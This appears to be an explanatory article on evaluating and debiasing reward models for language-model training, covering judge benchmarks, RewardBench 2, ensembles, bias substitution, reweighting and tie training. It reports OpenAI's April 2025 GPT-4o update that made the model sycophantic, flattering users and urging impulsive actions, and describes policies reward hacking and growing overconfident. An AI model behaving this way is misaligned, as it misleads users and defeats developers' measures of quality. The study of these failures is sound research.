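Easy comparisons can make a judge look much better than it is. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, but the judge was no better at choosing between similar responses. RewardBench 2 may have the same problem when its incorrect responses come from deliberately altered instructions.

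More capable judges did better. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2, whose correlation within prompts was 0.70. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so part of the more capable judges' advantage could come from sharing the preferences those scores reflect. Landesberg did not train any policies, so the effect on reinforcement learning is an inference.

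### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Good test results also preceded a failure in a widely used product. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

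OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

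This can happen without a fault in the primary signal. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Tests of each signal alone would give the same results in both cases. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

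Before release, OpenAI ran the model on test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

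The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. OpenAI said in an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added sycophancy tests and said that it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

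### Why benchmarks still help to choose reward models

There is strong evidence that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having them choose among 16 answers from one language model, on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Scores on the mathematics part of the benchmark predicted performance in mathematics and coding especially well. Because the correlation covers such a wide range of reward models, it is less informative for comparing two that are both near the top.

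Theory also supports using accuracy to judge reward models for best-of-n. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for this method, because only the order of the responses matters.

In reinforcement learning, a benchmark seems better at ruling out bad reward models than at finding the best. RewardBench 2 trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO. Poor reward models led to poor policies, but all those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, raising the policy's average on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60. These results count only the best checkpoint from several training settings, which hides any later decline from reward hacking.

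The policy did much worse when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy or was trained on different prompts, even with some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model depends on the policy. RewardBench 2 therefore advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model and data, instead of using the reward model itself.

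Lambert, one of those researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could also use the benchmark to choose a model for filtering data. The best-of-n results do not show that this works when data is selected from a pool of responses to different prompts. In the *Poolwise* experiments, a model's accuracy within prompts was a poor predictor of how well it made that kind of selection.

### Measurements that would settle the question

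A fair test would start with reward models that have similar benchmark scores but differ in other respects. Before training, researchers would have each one score many responses from the actual starting policy and measure:

- its accuracy on pairs of those responses, especially pairs close in quality
- the variance of its scores within prompts, and how much of it comes from differences between equally good responses
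- the share of tied pairs and the recovery in best-of-n.

They would then train the same policy with each reward model several times and compare the results at equal numbers of steps and at equal divergence from the starting model. Comparing only the best checkpoints would favor reward models that improve the policy quickly and would miss a later collapse in its performance. Repeating the experiment with policies from other model families would show whether any measurement predicts success in general or only for one pairing of policy and reward model.

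People would also have to judge the final policies. Gao, Aouad, Razin, Chen, Raychev and their colleagues all used learned models as the main standard of quality in their training or selection experiments. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues treated as the true reward, gave very different scores to equally correct answers in the Wimbledon example. If benchmark accuracy predicts people's ratings of policies as well as the other measurements do, developers can keep choosing reward models by benchmark. If variance or accuracy on the policy's own responses predicts those ratings better, each developer will need to test reward models on responses from the policy it intends to train.

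## Whether known biases can be removed from a score

Researchers have published many methods for correcting biases in reward model scores, such as a preference for long answers. A correction can nearly eliminate the correlation between score and length on a benchmark. It is much harder to show that a policy trained on the corrected score is better, because the policy may start to earn reward from another feature that has little to do with quality.

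### How the repairs work

The simplest repair subtracts a length term from the score. The developer can pick a fixed charge per token, or estimate how much the score depends on length and remove that amount. Lamparth and colleagues write the second version as

$$M_i(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures feature $i$, such as length, and $g_i$ is that feature's weight in the best linear prediction of the score from all the measured features. Because the formula projects the feature out of the score, they call it a projection. Suppose a regression finds that the score rises by 0.4 for every 100 extra tokens when confidence and formatting stay the same. A 350-token response then loses 1.4 points and a 150-token response loses 0.6. Other versions fit a curve instead of a straight line, or find the direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds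 to the feature and remove it.

A developer can also change the training data, for example by dropping pairs until preferred and rejected responses are equally long on average. Another method adds pairs in which the rejected response was written for a different prompt. Length and formatting do not help a reward model pick the preferred response in these pairs, so it has to use the prompt.

Some methods separate length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN (2024) gives the network two outputs and trains one to correlate with response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. After training, the developer discards the length output and uses the other as the score.

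A bias is easier to remove when the score is a weighted sum of named behaviours. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a model to preferences that a Gemma model had expressed while following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, which the researchers could see and change. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced how much a text's rating depended on whether users said they liked or disliked it. The effect also appeared on types of text left out of training.

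### Averaging several reward models

All of these repairs require the developer to know about the bias. Averaging the scores of several reward models does not. Suppose each model's score is the true quality $q$, plus an error $b$ that all the models share, plus an error $e_k$ of its own. The average of $n$ models is

$$\bar r = q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k$$

If the errors specific to each reward model are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, averaging four models reduces the standard deviation of this part of the error to 0.5, and averaging 16 reduces it to 0.25. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the models share. If every model adds 0.85 to the longer response's score, the average score also includes that extra 0.85.

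Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested averaging reward models on human preferences, after earlier work with synthetic labels had concluded that it was effective. They compared groups of reward models that were pretrained separately with groups that differed only in their later training on preferences. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more, as expected if models that share pretraining also share more errors. But averaging did not prevent several cases of reward hacking, because the models in each group made similar mistakes.

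Pretraining each model separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists alternatives that need less, such as giving one network several outputs or averaging the weights of several models into one. These usually start from a single pretrained network, so they lose the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which had worked best.

Newer results also suggest that combining reward models does not remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models have no shared bias, the quality of the trained policy approaches the best achievable level, with a shortfall proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If they share a bias, the policy approaches the one that the biased average would produce. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned school mathematics from the combined judgements of several language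 models. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but in long runs it still kept rising while accuracy fell.

Some developers train on the lowest score from a group of reward models instead of the average. This penalises responses on which the models disagree, but it doesn't correct a bias they all share, because a shared bias causes no disagreement.

### How a repair can move a bias

Lamparth and colleagues describe what they call reward bias substitution, in which a policy exploits a related feature after a repair stops it from exploiting the original one. Developers usually miss this because they estimate and check the repair on a fixed set of benchmark responses, but training depends on the responses the policy writes.

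Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The developer cares only about quality. On a benchmark where the three features are uncorrelated, regressing the score on them gives each a weight of 1. Subtracting length from the score leaves confidence plus quality, so repeating the regression gives a weight of 0 on length and still 1 on each of the other two.

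The features may be correlated in the starting policy's own responses. Long answers often contain more hedging, so let length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Long answers may also be slightly better, so let length and quality have a correlation of 0.25. If the features are normally distributed, the best policy under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has

$$\text{average of feature } j = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \rho_{jk}\,w_k$$

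where $w_k$ is the weight on feature $k$, $\rho_{jk}$ is its correlation with feature $j$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, here 1.

Before the repair, the weight on confidence raises average confidence by 1.0, but the weight on length lowers it by 0.5 because long answers contain more hedging, leaving it at 0.5. The repair removes the weight on length, so average confidence rises to 1.0 even though the weight on confidence has not changed. Average quality falls from 1.25 to 1.0 because the score no longer rewards length, which is correlated with quality.

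The table shows the same repair applied to four starting policies that differ only in these two correlations. It adapts the construction from Lamparth and colleagues' proof.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence, before → after | Average quality, before → after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Successful repair |
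| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Better quality, but more unwarranted confidence |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.25 → 1.0 | Bias moved to confidence, and worse quality |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark results are identical in all four cases because the reward model, the repair and the benchmark responses are the same. The outcome depends on how the features occur together in the policy's own responses, and the benchmark contains no information about that. It would not help to add benchmark responses, measure more of their features or know the true quality of each one.

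The proof shows that a benchmark cannot guarantee that a repair will succeed, but it does not show how often repairs fail. It also has an exception when the test responses come from the starting policy, because a developer can then estimate what the trained policy will write by giving more weight to responses with high repaired scores. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy almost never produces.

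Tests that only check the order of responses also miss changes in the spread of the scores. Removing a feature changes that spread, and a wider spread has the same effect as a weaker penalty. For example, a score might give length a weight of 0.5 and confidence and quality weights of 1. If length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality, subtracting it widens the spread by 26%, because the length term had been partly cancelling the other two.

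### Corrections that work only on average

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-n. One fits a smooth curve to the relationship between score and length and subtracts it from the score. This reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over all responses to AlpacaEval's prompts.

The repair worked much less well among responses to the same prompt, which are the only responses best-of-n compares. The correlation within prompts became negative for all four newer reward models, and for three of them it was farther from zero than before. On school mathematics, the correlation within prompts was positive for all five models after the repair, and larger than before for the four newer ones. The chosen answers' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others.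 In one case, accuracy on the mathematics questions fell by 3.6 points.

Prompt offsets help explain this. Some prompts need longer answers than others, and their scores may be higher or lower for reasons unrelated to length. A correction fitted to all responses together partly removes these differences between prompts and can be wrong for differences between responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues suggest estimating $g_i$ after subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the features. This avoids the loss of information that made centering bad for pooled selection, because it uses the averages only to estimate the length term.

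### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO. The scores came from the Llama 3.1 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and the training reward was

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The experiments used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with each run repeated on four random seeds. With $\lambda = 8$, cutting a response from 204 tokens to 170 raises the reward by 2.7 points if the reward model's own score stays the same.

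As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% would mean confidence was unrelated to correctness. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. The penalty caused the changes, since training without it left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels.

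Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy began earning reward through confidence instead of length. This is plausible because hedges add words and reward models give hedged answers lower scores. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the same reward model had scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one.

But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so the rise in confidence probably did not cause most of the loss. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that the policy needs to reach the right answer, in which case the penalty partly overcorrected. Either way, the penalty worked as intended but the policy got worse, and a developer who measured only length and MMLU would have missed the decline. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere.

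Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and been judged in the wrong by other users. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

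### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five only the retests showed this. Twelve others measured the trained policy and found an improvement, but did not report enough about other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's true quality had changed. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

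Twelve works still found better policies after the repairs, and a developer may reasonably accept a small increase in confidence in exchange for a large improvement in quality. Similarly, in a study outside the survey, people preferred the images from Ban and colleagues' generator after it was trained with vetoes for known failures. That preference is good evidence of an overall improvement, even without a list of every feature that changed.

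Some newer methods target several biases at once, such as the one Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) introduce in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. This leaves a policy fewer other biases to exploit. But the proof also applies to these methods if developers check them only on benchmark responses.

### Giving some training pairs more weight

Repairs to the training data try to stop the reward model from learning the bias at all. In public preference datasets, people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs, and reward models turn this mild preference into a strong one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, corrected such preferences by changing how much each pair counts in training, without collecting any new pairs. Their method has four steps:

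1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of its weights, and record each version's loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench.
3. Use the way these losses vary together to estimate how giving a pair more weight would change the loss on each part of the benchmark.
4. Find the weights that should make the model better on the hard pairs and worse on the easy ones, and train a new reward model with them.

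Style favors the wrong answer in the hard pairs and the right one in the easy pairs, so the fourth step aims for a model that relies less on style. The table shows average accuracy over five runs with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The detailed target has separate goals for subjects such as code and safety.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
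| Reweighted, simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17, so style mattered much less, but the model did not get better at judging content. Accuracy fell slightly on the normal pairs, where the styles match, and the gain on hard pairs was almost the same size as the loss on easy ones. RM-Bench also guided the reweighting, so it is a favourable test. SteerRM, a method that needs no retraining, raised a different reward model's accuracy on hard pairs by up to 13.2 points.

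An advantage of reweighting is that developers can investigate its side effects. The simple target made the model much worse at recognising good answers to harmless requests in the safety part of RM-Bench. The researchers traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs, confirmed the cause with an ablation, and used this finding to design the detailed target. Weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and to some extent in a Llama model. This suggests the weights reflect something about the data and not just one network.

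All these results are accuracies on fixed benchmarks. They show that the reward model relies less on style on those benchmarks. None of them measures how a policy trained on its scores would behave.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the preference data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in an irrelevant feature such as length, and one of them is labeled as preferred at random. Grouping similar scores after training also treats near-equal responses as equal, but ties change what the reward model learns.

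Since each response in a tie wins half the time, the average loss on a tie with a score gap of $m$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two responses get the same score. A model that adds 0.85 to the longer response has a loss of 0.78, so training reduces the length bonus. Ties don't directly change the weight for quality, because the two responses are equal in quality.

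When score gaps are small, the size of the reduction has a simple upper bound:

$$\frac{\text{weight with ties}}{\text{weight without ties}} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ is their average squared difference in the irrelevant feature, and $\sigma^2$ is the same average for ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties, at most 75% of the weight remains when $\sigma^2$ equals $\lambda_0$, and at most 37.5% when $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$. Ties therefore remove more of the weight when the tied responses differ more in the irrelevant feature.

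Moya and colleagues tested this in the hotel experiment, where irrelevant facts such as lobby size correlated with quality during training.

| Correlation in the test pairs | Ordinary pairs only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties recovered about half of the lost accuracy when the correlation was suppressed and most of it when the correlation was reversed, without reducing accuracy on familiar pairs. This is stronger evidence than a lower correlation with a known feature, because the researchers changed the correlation and checked whether the choices were still right. But they knew exactly which hotels were equally good. They also trained models with DPO rather than training separate reward models, and measured choices between two hotels rather than the quality of free-form answers.

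With real text, someone has to decide which responses are tied. In the LessWrong comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, one commenter pointed out that developers can match responses only by their best judgement of quality. Another agreed that ties cannot correct errors in that judgement, but said they still reduce reliance on features that only a hastier judge would reward. If people have a good reason to prefer the longer response, labelling the pair a tie teaches the model to ignore something useful.

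Ties do not automatically prevent substitution either. In the worked example, ties between responses that differ only in length would reduce the weight on length but could leave confidence at full weight, as the subtraction did. Ties between responses that differ in both length and confidence could reduce both weights.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) examined which ties are worth using. A tie has no effect if the model already scores the two responses equally. For the same difference in features, a tie that the model scores 2 points apart produces an update nearly eight times as large as one that it scores 0.2 points apart. These updates do not always help, because training adjusts the other weights at the same time, and some ties increase the model's reliance on irrelevant features.

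Finding the best ties exactly requires heavy computation and a measure of the irrelevant features. A rule that needs less computation is to score all the candidates and keep those with the largest gaps. The researchers prove that this rule is the best choice on average if only the gaps are known and the candidates' features follow a particular normal distribution. In experiments that included language models, both approaches needed fewer ties than random selection to achieve about the same reduction.

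### What would show that a bias is gone

Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the trained policies can distinguish outcomes of a repair that a benchmark cannot. A developer would train one policy with the original score and another with the repaired one, then compare their true quality and their use of other irrelevant features. A successful repair raises true quality and leaves the use of those features unchanged, within the margin of error.

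Testing a repair does not always require a full training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting models from different families, since the same repair can help one model and harm another. At a minimum, the developer should track length, confidence and sycophancy, and report the spread of the scores before and after the repair. Whoever judges true quality should not use the reward model or rubric that supplied the training signal.

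If subtracting the full length term lowers quality, the developer can try subtracting only part of it. If subtracting half improves quality, for example, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction also lowers quality, length probably carried useful information. In the third row of the worked example, quality falls by 0.025 for each tenth of the length term removed, so no partial correction would help.

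Even good results on all these measures would cover only the measured features. A policy could stop exploiting length, show no change in confidence or sycophancy, and still develop a habit that no one measured, such as mentioning goblins.
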